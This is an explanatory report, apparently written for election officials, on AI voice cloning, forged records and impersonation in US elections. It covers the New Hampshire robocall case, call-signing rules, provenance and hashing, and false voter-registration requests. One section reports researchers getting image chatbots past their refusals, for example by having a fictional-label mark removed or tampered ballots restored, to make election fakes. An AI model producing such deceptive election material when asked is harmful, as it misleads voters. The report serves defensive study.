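Lingo signed 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls at level A. It should have used level B at most, because it knew Life but had not checked Sullivan's number and had no evidence that Life could use it. Lingo normally gave level A to numbers that it had assigned itself. But some customers, including Life, had lines that could display numbers from other phone companies. Lingo gave those calls level A too if the customer had certified that it would identify its own clients and that it had verified their numbers. Life did so by ticking a box on a one-page form in July 2021. According to the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo later also cited its past research on Life and 16 years of Life's calling patterns.

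The FCC concluded that mistakenly giving the calls the top level had made other phone companies less likely to block or flag them. It is uncertain how many calls received that level. By the FCC's figures, Lingo carried about four in ten of the calls, and other companies carried the rest. Shortly before the FCC published its case, Lingo said that it had given level A to 13,235 calls from Life showing that phone number, which is more than Life had counted in total. The FCC had no time to check this figure and left it out of the case.

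Lingo's defence deserves some weight. FCC Commissioner Nathan Simington voted for the case with reservations. In *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* (2024), he argued that Lingo "probably complied with industry standards" because the FCC had never set out how thoroughly a phone company must check its customers. He thought the agency was making a new rule by punishing Lingo for breaking it. The majority replied in effect that the technical standard already gave examples of acceptable evidence, such as the phone company having assigned the number to the customer, and that a blanket form was not evidence.

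A stricter check on the number would still leave a larger gap, because no step in the process involves listening to the call, so the signature is no evidence of who is speaking. If Kramer had rented a New Hampshire number from Lingo in his own name, Lingo could properly have signed every call at level A, and voters would have heard the same cloned voice. The customer may also not be the person who ordered the calls. Lingo's customer was Life, and Kramer was the client of Life's sister company.

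The system also covers only phone calls. A text message that claims to come from the county clerk carries no attestation level at all.

### When a robocall is legal

Two federal statutes applied to the New Hampshire calls. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

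On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Kramer's calls, which news coverage often linked to the ruling, played a recorded message. The act would therefore have covered them even if a human impressionist had read the script. The ruling matters more for software that holds a live conversation with a voter, which doesn't use a recording.

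The ruling still allows AI voices in political calls if the person called has agreed beforehand, and the Brennan Center pointed out that voters can easily give this consent without realising it. Political calls to landlines do not need consent at all. People over 65 are more likely than others to use a landline, so many older voters have less protection. FCC rules require recorded and artificial messages to identify the caller and give a phone number, but an impostor can give false ones.

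The robocall statute requires consent from the person who answers the call, but not from the person whose voice the caller has copied. A group could therefore satisfy the consent rule while playing consenting voters a clone of the secretary of state's voice, although laws against fraud and voter intimidation might still apply.

### Fines, a trial and a lawsuit

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for the false number. It started from $1,000 a call, doubled that because the conduct was deliberate, egregious and harmful, and multiplied by the 3,000 calls its staff had individually verified. AI was an aggravating factor, but the offence would have been the same without it. Kramer never contested the proposed fine. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he had refused to pay. The FCC can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department for collection.

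Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed, payable in four instalments over a year. The settlement also changed what Lingo has to check:

- It may give level A only to calls that show a number it assigned to the caller itself.
- It must obtain documents confirming the name, address and phone number of any customer who buys the type of line that Life used, and find out what business the customer is in.
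- It must confirm that no court or agency has found against the customer in a robocall case.
- It must make similar checks on other phone companies before passing on their calls, and must refuse payment in cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency.

The first of these duties would have prevented the New Hampshire calls from getting level A. But the duties bind only Lingo and expire after three years, in August 2027, unless the FCC extends them for a breach.

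New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Juries do not give reasons, but Kramer had made two main arguments. He argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the calendar, and the state voted early anyway. He also said he had meant the calls as a warning about AI, which he called his "one good deed this year".

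The straw-poll argument would not help somebody who made such calls before a general election. It was disputable even in New Hampshire, because the party still seated the state's delegates at its convention. The evidence that Kramer meant the calls as a warning is mixed. He said publicly that he wanted regulation, but only after the magician had exposed him. On the Monday after the calls, he sent the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. A jury can doubt that explanation and still find that prosecutors have not proved their case.

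Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had more success in a civil suit, in which Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting settled. The court approved the agreement with Life and Voice Broadcasting on 29 May 2025, according to Free Speech For People's *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters' Robocall Lawsuit* (2025). Kramer did not appear, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true.

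In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge proposed awarding each voter $7,500. She added $500 under the robocall statute to $2,000 under two state laws, then tripled the sum because Kramer had acted knowingly. She found him liable under the robocall statute's clause on residential lines, though he was not there to argue for an exemption. His acquittal did not protect him, because a civil claim needs less proof than a criminal charge and the plaintiffs relied on different statutes.

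The court entered judgment on 21 November 2025 and barred Kramer from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He said he would not pay the $22,500 either, because a jury had already acquitted him.

The judgment is weaker as a precedent than it looks. Nobody argued Kramer's side at the end, and the magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that prohibits intimidating voters. Other courts disagree on whether they can. All three plaintiffs recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway. This did not matter legally, because the statute also covers attempts, but it means the case provides little evidence of how many people the calls kept from voting.

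### Changes to the rules up to December 2026

Since the New Hampshire calls, the FCC has worked on the weaknesses in call signing that they exposed, mostly through proposals. One rule it did adopt, published in August 2025, covers phone companies that hire others to help them sign calls. According to PolicyRisk's *FCC Cracks Down on Robocalls with Strict Caller ID Rules* (2025), these companies must choose the attestation levels themselves and use their own certificates. This stops them from handing the decision to someone else, but Lingo had made the decision itself, relying on its customer for the facts.

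In December 2025 the agency proposed that phones show a verified caller name whenever they show that a call has level A. The notice, in the Federal Register (2025), also proposed measures to tell people which calls come from outside the United States. A name could be more useful than a number, because a voter who hears what sounds like the governor while the screen shows a marketing firm has a reason to hang up. It would help less if the impostor had registered a company called something like "Granite State Voter Information", so its value depends on how well the phone company checks its customers.

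Simington's complaint about missing standards turned out to be justified. In April 2026, in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), the FCC acknowledged a gap between phone companies' general duty to know their customers and the rigorous steps needed to protect the public. It asked for comment on what companies should have to find out about new and renewing customers, and how they should verify and later recheck that information. In an accompanying statement (FCC, 2026), the chairman said that some phone companies still were not vetting enough. A further proposal in May covered how companies check other phone companies that send them calls.

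On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to stop several Chinese telecom firms from getting US phone numbers directly (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). That may reduce scam calls from abroad, but it would not have affected a consultant in New Orleans using American companies.

Meanwhile, the FCC was considering loosening its consent rules. The Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked it to let political callers use recorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The number of calls would be limited and recipients could refuse more, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). The group argued that the change would help campaigns reach more voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, and that the present rules restrict political speech, according to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political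 robocalls before midterms* (2026).

Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, answered that a ruling so close to the election would invite abuse. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez also opposed the request. Schenck (2026), in *AI-generated political robocalls could flood your phone if FCC green-lights petition*, reported a commissioner's warning of a "tsunami of robocalls". The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms.

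If the FCC agreed, calls like Kramer's would remain illegal under laws against deception and intimidation, but they would be harder to stop. Unsolicited political calls to mobiles in an artificial voice are now usually illegal whatever the message, so a phone company or regulator can act without judging whether the message is true. If such calls became lawful, enforcers would have to pick out the deceptive ones from many legitimate ones, probably in the last days of a campaign. The group's argument about languages is fair, but campaigns can already use AI voices to call voters who agree to it.

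### Where somebody could have stopped the calls

The calls took less than an hour, so only a check made before they began could have prevented them. Voice Broadcasting had the best opportunity to make one. It is the only company known to have had both the recording and the instruction to display Sullivan's number, and somebody there had added a line to the recording. A company in that position could require written permission from anyone whose voice a political message appears to use, a check that a better clone would not defeat.

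Lingo or Life could have used an even simpler check by sending a one-time code to any number from another phone company before letting a customer display it. The code would have gone to Sullivan's phone, so Kramer could not have supplied it. The industry standard already accepts evidence that a customer has access to a number, so the FCC could require this proof without redesigning the system. Kramer might then have used a number of his own, but voters would not have seen the local name on their screens, and investigators would have had a direct lead to him.

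A correct level B would have been a weaker obstacle, because the receiving phone companies weigh the level with other information and many legitimate calls also carry level B. It would still have given them less reason to trust the calls. The voice-cloning service could have refused to copy a president's voice. This works for famous people, but a service is unlikely to recognise a county clerk's voice, and impostors can use software that runs on their own computers.

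In *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, Starks (2024) argued that the voice and the number were most dangerous in combination. He said that easier cloning gave the message its impact and that Lingo could have limited the damage. Older cases support both points. In 2020, robocalls told Texas voters that the primary was a day later than it was, and the FCC later fined two other men more than $5 million for a separate robocall campaign that year to discourage voting. Neither case depended on AI, and better checks on customers would help against calls made with or without it.

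The fine, the trial and the lawsuit all came after the primary. They may discourage other political consultants, who have businesses and reputations to lose, especially now that Kramer, who believed nobody could trace him, has been traced. They are unlikely to deter somebody overseas, and Kramer's refusal to pay makes them a weaker deterrent at home too. If tracing takes hours instead of days, it can also help phone companies block a second wave of calls.

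### What an election office can do about fake calls

An election office can't control the companies in the chain, but it can notice fake calls early because people who receive them tend to call back the number on their screen. Sullivan got her first callback about two minutes after Kramer's scheduled start time. If the next fake calls used the county clerk's voice, showed the election office's number, and went out on the Sunday evening before an election, the first callbacks would reach an empty office. In the last week before an election, the office should forward its main line to someone on duty, who should treat several confused callers in a row as a warning of fake calls.

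That person needs to know to ask for the time of the call, the number on the screen and a saved voicemail, which investigators need to trace the call. The state attorney general's office should have these details the same night. Sullivan reported the calls on Monday morning, and the White House confirmed that day that the recording was fake, so New Hampshire voters had about a day to hear the correction. If the calls came on the eve of an election, voters would have only hours.

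The office can also make its own calls easier to tell apart from fake ones. If it sends automated reminders, it should use a number that its phone company assigned to it, so that the company can sign the calls at level A. If it has a hotline that only receives calls, it can ask its phone company to put the number on the industry's do-not-originate list, which phone companies use to block calls that display a listed number. It can also tell voters in advance that it never announces a change of polling place or date by phone alone, so that a voter who gets such a call knows to look up the office's number and call it.

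## Fake official statements, websites and records shown to the public

A voter who doubts a call from the county can look up the election office's number, but most people do this online, where an impostor can also put up a page. Suppose that three days before an election, a text message links to a page with the county seal. The page announces in clear prose that a polling place has moved and gives a phone number for questions. The Brennan Center warned in 2023 that generative AI can read the code of a real election website and produce scores of copies, so voters can no longer judge much from a page's wording and design, and they need some mark that a forger cannot copy.

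### The ending of the web address

Anyone can buy a .com or .org address within minutes, but only governments in the United States and bodies they control may hold a .gov address. These governments include states, counties, towns and tribes as well as federal agencies. CISA runs the registry, confirms that each applicant represents the government it names, and does not charge for addresses. A more convincing copy of a county's page does not help a forger get a .gov address, because approval does not depend on the page.

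The protection a .gov address offers depends on how well the registry checks applicants. In 2019, before CISA took over the registry, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a researcher had obtained a .gov address in the name of a small Rhode Island town by using a fake letterhead and a free phone number. The registry then tightened its rules. Since AI can now forge a letter in seconds, the registry's safest check is to call the town directly.

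Too few election offices use .gov. In 2022, the Center for Democracy and Technology found that about one in four election websites used it. CISA promoted the switch before the 2024 election, so the share today is probably higher. Switching takes work, because a clerk with one permanent employee has to change email addresses, printed forms and links. But states can't tell voters to distrust every election site without .gov while many genuine county sites end in .com, .org or .us.

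Voters also have to read the web address correctly. An address with ".gov" in the middle but a different ending belongs to whoever owns that ending. Phone browsers often show only part of the address. Someone who is unsure can ignore the link and reach the county through the state election website.

### Check marks and watermarks

On social media, the nearest equivalent is a verified account. X, formerly Twitter, used to give check marks only to accounts whose identity it had confirmed, then began selling them. Impostors soon posed as the Internal Revenue Service and the Illinois Department of Transportation, according to the Brennan Center. X introduced a grey mark for government accounts, but in October 2023 many of the most populous counties still lacked one. A hijacked account also keeps its mark. In January 2024 an intruder used the Securities and Exchange Commission's verified X account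 to announce a decision the agency had not made.

A watermark is hard to reproduce on paper, but in a scan it is only part of the image, and AI can keep it while changing the words around it. A watermark on a screen is therefore not reliable evidence that a document is genuine. Election officials told the Brennan Center that they feared records they release under open-records laws would be altered this way. A forger could insert false names into a real certificate of electors and keep the watermark. Somebody could also alter genuine video to make election workers appear to destroy ballots.

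### How a hash exposes a changed record

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the entire contents of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and a changed file gives a different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whether the file holds one digit or an hour of video.

Suppose a county releases a record of how many ballots one precinct rejected. To keep the example small, the file holds a single character, the figure 1. Somebody changes it to a 2 and circulates the copy as the county's own record. Anyone can reproduce these results on a home computer:

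| Contents of the file | SHA-256 hash begins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 1, followed by a line break | 4355a46b |

The altered copy's hash looks nothing like the original's. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, and making a forgery more convincing does not help. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that an invisible line break changes the hash as completely as a false figure does. So does saving a document again, taking a screenshot, or sending a video through an app that compresses it. A mismatch therefore shows only that two files differ, and most differences are innocent.

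A hash alone has another weakness, because a forger who posts a doctored record can post its matching hash beside it. The office can fix this by digitally signing the hash with a secret key that the forger does not have, just as a state's mail server signs its email. The C2PA provenance standard applies the same idea to photographs and video by attaching signed information to each file, but social networks often remove that information from uploaded files.

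Few voters would run these checks. They would need to know that the hash existed, get the exact file instead of a screenshot, run a program on it, and find the official hash on the county's real website, where they could read the official record anyway. People who do not know that the office always signs its files would also have no reason to suspect an unsigned one.

Hashes and signatures mainly help reporters, courts and the election office. A clerk who keeps an untouched copy of every released file, with its hash and the date, can show within minutes what the county handed over. Posting each record on the office's .gov site on the day of release helps more, because anyone can then compare a suspect copy with the official one.

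### The fake videos of autumn 2024

On 24 October 2024, a video spreading on X showed someone opening mail ballots that seemed to come from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up those marked for Donald Trump and keeping those marked for Kamala Harris. The county's Board of Elections called the video fake within hours, pointing out that the envelope and other materials were not the county's.

The next day the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and CISA jointly stated that Russian influence actors had "manufactured and amplified" the video. They did not mention AI, and no public evidence suggests that anyone used it. The footage looks like a staged scene with printed props. Researchers at Clemson University tied the video to the Russian operation Storm-1516.

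The county could answer quickly because its staff knew what their own envelopes looked like. A more careful forger could copy a real envelope from a photograph, with or without AI, and the copy would pass this visual check. Evidence that the alleged event did not happen is a stronger answer. A county that logs each returned envelope can compare the log with the envelopes in storage and show that none is missing. That takes longer, so an office needs a first statement that it can issue at once, explaining what it is checking and when it will report back.

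The FBI then had to disown videos made in its name. On 2 November it identified two, one claiming that the bureau had arrested groups for ballot fraud and the other about Harris's husband, Doug Emhoff. On election day it disowned a fake news clip in which the FBI supposedly urged Americans to "vote remotely" because of a terrorist threat at polling places, and a video with a fabricated press release about prison managers rigging inmates' votes. The remote voting clip was the most dangerous for voters, because anyone who believed it might have stayed at home.

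Reporters were ready to repeat Bucks County's correction because the county was in a swing state in the last two weeks of a presidential campaign. A rural clerk in a quiet year might issue the same denial and reach only a few hundred people.

AI played a modest part in the 2024 US election. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* pointed out that prominent people could spread false claims without it. Trump repeatedly said that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and that October more than half of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

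### Warnings and fakes before the 2026 midterms

During the off-year elections of November 2025, Utah's lieutenant governor, Deirdre Henderson, warned voters on X about an AI-generated image of fake results posted before the polls closed, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). Because no genuine results exist before the polls close, an election office can prepare a rebuttal by announcing in advance the earliest time it will release results.

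The FBI's public warning of October 2026 was mainly about money and personal data. In its main examples (Markovic 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*), some criminals posed as candidates, sometimes in a cloned voice, to ask for donations or sell merchandise that never arrived. Others invited people to invest in a "campaign pool" that would supposedly pay out if the candidate won.

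In one scheme that imitated election offices, a text or email told people they were not registered to vote and linked to a fake state registration page that collected their personal details. The FBI treated this as identity theft, but it could also keep someone from voting. An unregistered person who fills in the fake form may believe they have registered and miss the real deadline.

Foreign operations were also active. In early September, a project that tracks Russian bots reported AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. The videos carried the logos of real news organisations, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). Their audience was smaller than the view counts suggested, because fake engagement pushed some clips to 200,000 views in the first hour.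 The counts then stopped rising, and hardly anyone liked or reposted the clips.

Storm-1516 also returned. On 20 October, videos that researchers traced to it made baseless accusations of sexual assault against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, and one post passed 1.3 million views. Two Democratic lawmakers described a classified intelligence report on Russia's use of AI against candidates, but the agencies had found no proof that Russia had tried to hack the election system or campaign networks.

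### Asking a chatbot to make or spot a fake

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested AI tools both for creating election falsehoods and for helping voters check them. In the first test, its researchers took claims and profiles from election deniers' social media and put the claims to six chatbots. All six rejected the claims, even under pressure, but half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center. Many of the broken links led to federal pages that the administration had taken down.

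The next test was whether the tools would make fake evidence. Most chatbots refused to write 100 prompts for deceptive images, but xAI's Grok wrote them. Every tool given those prompts produced some convincing fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) lists images of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo on official-looking letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters.

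Refusals were easy to get around. A slower version of ChatGPT would make a Homeland Security memo only if it was marked as fictional, and refused to remove the mark. The fast version removed it on request. A tool from the video company Runway replaced ballots with ordinary mail in a scene of tampering, and Google's Gemini put the ballots back.

In October the researchers repeated their spring tests on six image generators. Only OpenAI had made real safety improvements, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, and its fast version no longer made a realistic memo. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

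An older test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, found that four image tools, given 40 prompts in the run-up to the 2024 election, produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. The two tests used different prompts and tools, so their results cannot show a trend. They do show that an election office should not rely on AI companies to stop a forger who tries more than once.

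The final test is the most relevant to a voter who wants to check a suspicious image. The researchers showed the fakes to the chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves, and some attributed fakes to real photographers or events.

California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires AI companies to label the images they generate with provenance data and to offer free tools for detecting AI-made media. Norden explained that other companies' tools need not be able to read these labels. ChatGPT may therefore miss a label that Gemini added. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that, after the law took effect, most chatbots did not check for the labels at all.

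A common labeling standard would help, and the companies seem able to agree on one. But a forger could still use software that adds no label or take a screenshot that drops it. So while a label is good evidence that an image is AI-made, the lack of one is not evidence that the image is real.

### Do rumour pages and advance warnings work?

Some election offices run rumour-control pages, which list false claims alongside the facts. The best-known was CISA's, which began in 2020. Researchers have also tested prebunking, which gives people accurate information before they encounter a false claim, often with a warning that somebody may try to mislead them.

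In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (2025), Carey, Fogarty and colleagues tested two kinds of message on about 3,760 Americans just before the 2022 midterms. One group read how Republican judges and officials had rejected Trump's fraud claims. A second read CISA material on how officials secure elections, with a warning about misinformation. A third read something unrelated. The table shows the share of each group who then said that Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner in 2020.

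| | Unrelated text | Republican officials | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Republicans | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |

The Republican officials' message and the prebunking message also raised confidence in the 2020 vote count. When the researchers questioned people again in December and January, most effects of the officials' message were no longer detectable, while prebunking still reduced some beliefs about fraud. This is weak evidence that prebunking lasts longer, because neither message's later estimates differed measurably from its first ones. In a parallel experiment in Brazil, prebunking worked better than statements from allies of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro.

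The warning may have been the weak part of the message. In January 2023, the researchers gave some Americans the security information with the warning and others the information alone. Only the version without the warning clearly raised confidence and reduced beliefs about fraud. However, the warning helped people tell true statements from false ones, and the direct comparison between the two versions was inconclusive on beliefs about fraud. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, suggested in Lucy Institute's *'Prebunking' false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people in a polarised setting who hear that somebody may mislead them can grow more sceptical of the message itself.

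AI can also write the advance information. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,432 registered voters recruited in the last days of the 2024 campaign. Some read an AI-written article or talked to a chatbot that countered rumours about voter rolls or noncitizen voting, while others got AI-written material on unrelated topics. Everyone then read real published articles that spread the rumours.

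On a scale from 0 to 10, prebunking lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points immediately and by 0.20 points after the election, in a follow-up that reached 81% of participants. It also lowered belief in rumours that the material had not covered by nearly half a point. Confidence in the national election initially rose by 0.16 points, but the later gain was too small to distinguish from zero. By then, the election result had changed Republicans' confidence far more than the prebunking article had. Participants' confidence in the election in their own county did not change significantly. An earlier study, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), followed 4,293 voters in August 2024 and also found lasting effects only on belief in rumours.

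The chatbot's advantage over a plain article was unclear, partly because only about one participant in nine received an article. A small office can therefore start with a page of text. According to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, the researchers have put a tool online that drafts such articles from trusted material, and they hope election officials will use it. Someone in the office must still check every draft, because the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests often made factual errors.

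These gains are real but small, and the experiments took place in more favourable conditions than ordinary life. Participants had agreed to read what the researchers gave them, whereas a county's rumour page reaches only those who visit it. Longer material also loses readers. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), an online experiment with about 750 US adults in July 2026, 15% of those assigned to learn the strategies behind misinformation dropped out, mostly on the briefing pages, compared with 8% of the others.

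None of these experiments tested a forged notice about a polling place or a correction issued hours after a fake. They mostly support publishing short, factual descriptions of procedure before an election, such as how the county tracks each mail ballot from printing to counting. These descriptions can leave out the general warning about liars. Election offices can also ask respected local figures from the more distrustful party to confirm the facts publicly, since the largest change among Republicans came from hearing Republican officials.

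### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, somebody caught on a real recording can claim that it is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. In 2017, Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by calling real scandals fake, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving one of four politicians, and some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. The statements either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents. Both kinds raised support for the politician among supporters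 and opponents, and they worked better than silence or an apology. A fact-check could erase the gain.

The dividend was mostly limited to written reports. When participants saw video of the scandal, calling it fake largely failed, apart from one result in one study. But the paper was submitted in April 2022, before AI video became common, and video may persuade fewer people now. The experiments also did not include sound recordings on their own, which are easier to dismiss because cloned voices are so good.

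People can also falsely claim that someone else's evidence is fake. In 2024 Trump dismissed genuine images of the crowds at Harris's rallies as AI-made. The Atlantic Council (2024) distinguished this from the usual liar's dividend because he was denying evidence of an opponent's popularity. Similarly, if a county releases camera footage to disprove a claim of ballot stuffing, the accusers can call the footage fake.

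The county's best protection is evidence from people it does not control. Party observers who watched the count can confirm what the camera recorded. The office can also release the full recording instead of a clip, and give a copy to a court or the state when the dispute begins so that it cannot swap the file later. These steps also protect the public from officials, because a clerk who did mishandle ballots could otherwise dismiss a real recording as AI-generated.

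### Laws on deceptive election media

More than half of the states have passed laws on political deepfakes. These laws generally either require a label or ban deceptive media near an election. Texas, for example, made it a crime in 2019 to create a deepfake video intended to hurt a candidate or influence an election and publish it within 30 days of the vote. The Brennan Center reviewed state AI bills in August 2024 and found that they dealt almost exclusively with political deepfakes.

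A label can satisfy the law without informing viewers. The National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake in which Talarico appeared to read out his old social media posts, with "AI Generated" in tiny capitals in the bottom corner, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Other uses hardly need a label. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes an Andrew Cuomo advertisement that showed him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows, which frequent internet users would immediately recognise as AI.

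Bans have faced First Amendment challenges. California passed two laws in September 2024, after a parody advertisement that cloned Kamala Harris's voice spread widely. One let people sue over materially deceptive election content, including fakes of election officials and ballots. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who made the parody, challenged the laws in court.

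Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law that October and struck down both in August 2025. He found that the first law restricted political speech, including satire, far more than necessary, because opponents could answer false speech with true speech. He ruled that the second conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kohls also challenged Minnesota's criminal ban, but in January 2025 a federal judge declined to block it and did not decide whether it was constitutional.

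The ruling on satire has a strong argument behind it, because a law broad enough to cover every misleading picture of a candidate would let politicians take critics to court in the last weeks of a campaign. But relying on rebuttal instead of a law works poorly against a forged notice on election eve, when there is no time to reply and the people misled may not vote at all.

A narrower law would probably survive a constitutional challenge. In a 2018 case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court remarked that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A state could forbid anyone to impersonate an election office to give voters a false date, place or rule, whatever technology the impostor used. Such a law would cover the fake page about the polling place but not parody. It could be enforced only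 against people within reach of American courts, so it would not have helped against the video from Russia.

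## Requests made in a voter's name

Election offices often accept personal details as proof of a voter's identity, and fake registration pages collect those same details. An impostor who has them can therefore contact the office in the voter's name, usually without having to meet an official.

Voters can complete four common transactions remotely. Practice varies by state, but the usual pattern looks like this:

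| Transaction | Usual proof | Where an impostor could find it | What can expose a false request later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering or changing an address online | Name, birth date, and a driver's licence number or part of a Social Security number | Voter rolls, data brokers, stolen data | Notice to the old address; a problem at the polls |
| Asking for a mail ballot | Similar details, sometimes only name and birth date | The same | Notice to the registered address; ballot tracking; a signature or witness check on the returned ballot |
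| Cancelling a registration | Similar details, or a signed form | The same | County review; a postcard; a provisional ballot |
| Phoning the office | Name, birth date and address | Voter rolls, social media | Notice to the registered address |

In all the known cases of false requests, people used ordinary programs or filled in web forms by hand, so these cases show which safeguards worked before AI was involved.

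### What a registration website checks

In most states, people who register online must enter a number from their state motor vehicle agency. The Institute for Responsive Government's *Modernizing Voter Registration* explains that states require it so the registration system can fetch the person's signature from their licence record. Staff later use that signature for tasks such as verifying a mail ballot. Several states have since opened their sites to people without such a number. On paper forms, people without a licence generally give the last four digits of their Social Security number. In Vermont, according to Election Assistance Commission instructions, an applicant with neither writes "NONE" and the state assigns a number.

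A correct licence number shows that the applicant knows the number, which is weaker evidence of identity than having the licence. *Voter Identity Theft*, by Sweeney, Yoo and Zang, examined the websites where voters could change an existing registration in 2016 and found them in 35 states and the District of Columbia. Along with a name and birth date, 15 sites accepted an address, 27 accepted a licence number, and three accepted the last four digits of a Social Security number. Some sites accepted more than one of these.

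The researchers found sellers or public sources for all of these details. *America's Data Crisis* (Pults, 2023) describes how states compile and distribute voters' data, and a subsidiary of the credit bureau Experian had sold 3.1 million records, including Social Security numbers, to an identity theft service. Sweeney and her colleagues estimated that submitting false changes for 1% of the voters on all 36 sites would cost between $10,081 and $24,926. For Alaska alone, the estimate was $1. These estimates cover only submitting the requests, and the researchers acknowledged that office procedures could have stopped some of them. States have also changed their sites since 2016.

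Before California's June 2016 primary, someone with voters' Social Security numbers and other details used the state website to change the party affiliations of voters in Riverside County, according to the district attorney. The changes seem to have affected up to several hundred Republicans, and only registered Republicans could vote in their party's primary. One voter found the change on 11 April when he looked up his record, but many learned of it at the polling place. Most of them received provisional ballots, which did not count because the rolls no longer listed them as Republicans. The state had reportedly not kept enough website logs to identify the computers involved.

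The Riverside voters would have had weeks to correct their records if the state had written to them when the changes arrived. For a change of address, the letter must go to the old address as well as the new one, since an impostor may control the new one. The letter also has to arrive before the registration deadline, which can be up to 30 days before an election.

A provisional ballot is a weaker remedy, because it helps only if the rules allow officials to undo the false change. In a 2015 survey that Sweeney and colleagues cite, 24 states did not count provisional ballots cast in the wrong precinct, where a voter whose address was falsified might well go. In 2016 officials counted 62% of provisional ballots in full. An office that keeps the earlier version of each record, with the time and source of every change, can restore the voter's registration and count the ballot in the right place.

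### False ballot requests in Miami-Dade and Wisconsin

At 9:11 p.m. on Saturday 7 July 2012, a request for an absentee ballot reached the website of the elections department in Miami-Dade County, Florida. Five more followed by 9:25. Election Academy's *Miami "Phantom Ballots" Case Highlights New Frontiers for Fraud* (2013), quoting the Miami Herald, reports that 2,552 requests arrived within two and a half weeks, all in the names of voters who had not asked for ballots. The requests seemed to target three races in the August primary. A grand jury concluded that somebody had written a program to submit them, according to CNN (2013).

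The department's software flagged the requests, and staff did not send the ballots. The scheme was discovered because the requests came faster than a person could type and from a handful of internet addresses. According to eWeek, these addresses belonged to overseas relay services, in countries including Ireland, England and India, that hid the true source. The grand jury found that the site's basic security had done nothing to stop the attacker. The Miami Herald reported that an initial criminal investigation ended without charges because nobody could identify the person responsible.

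Later attackers can avoid these mistakes by using a program that spaces its requests over weeks and sends them through many home internet connections. Neither step requires AI, though an AI coding tool would help someone who cannot program. An office that watches only for rapid requests and repeated internet addresses will therefore catch only careless attackers. Anyone who wants to cast the stolen ballots must still have them delivered somewhere, so many requests for one mailing address remain a strong warning sign.

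An attacker who only wants to cause disruption doesn't need to receive the ballots. In some places, a voter whose record shows a mail ballot must bring the blank ballot to the polling place or vote provisionally. Fake requests that send ballots to voters' own homes could therefore still cause queues, although voters who received ballots they hadn't requested could call the election office.

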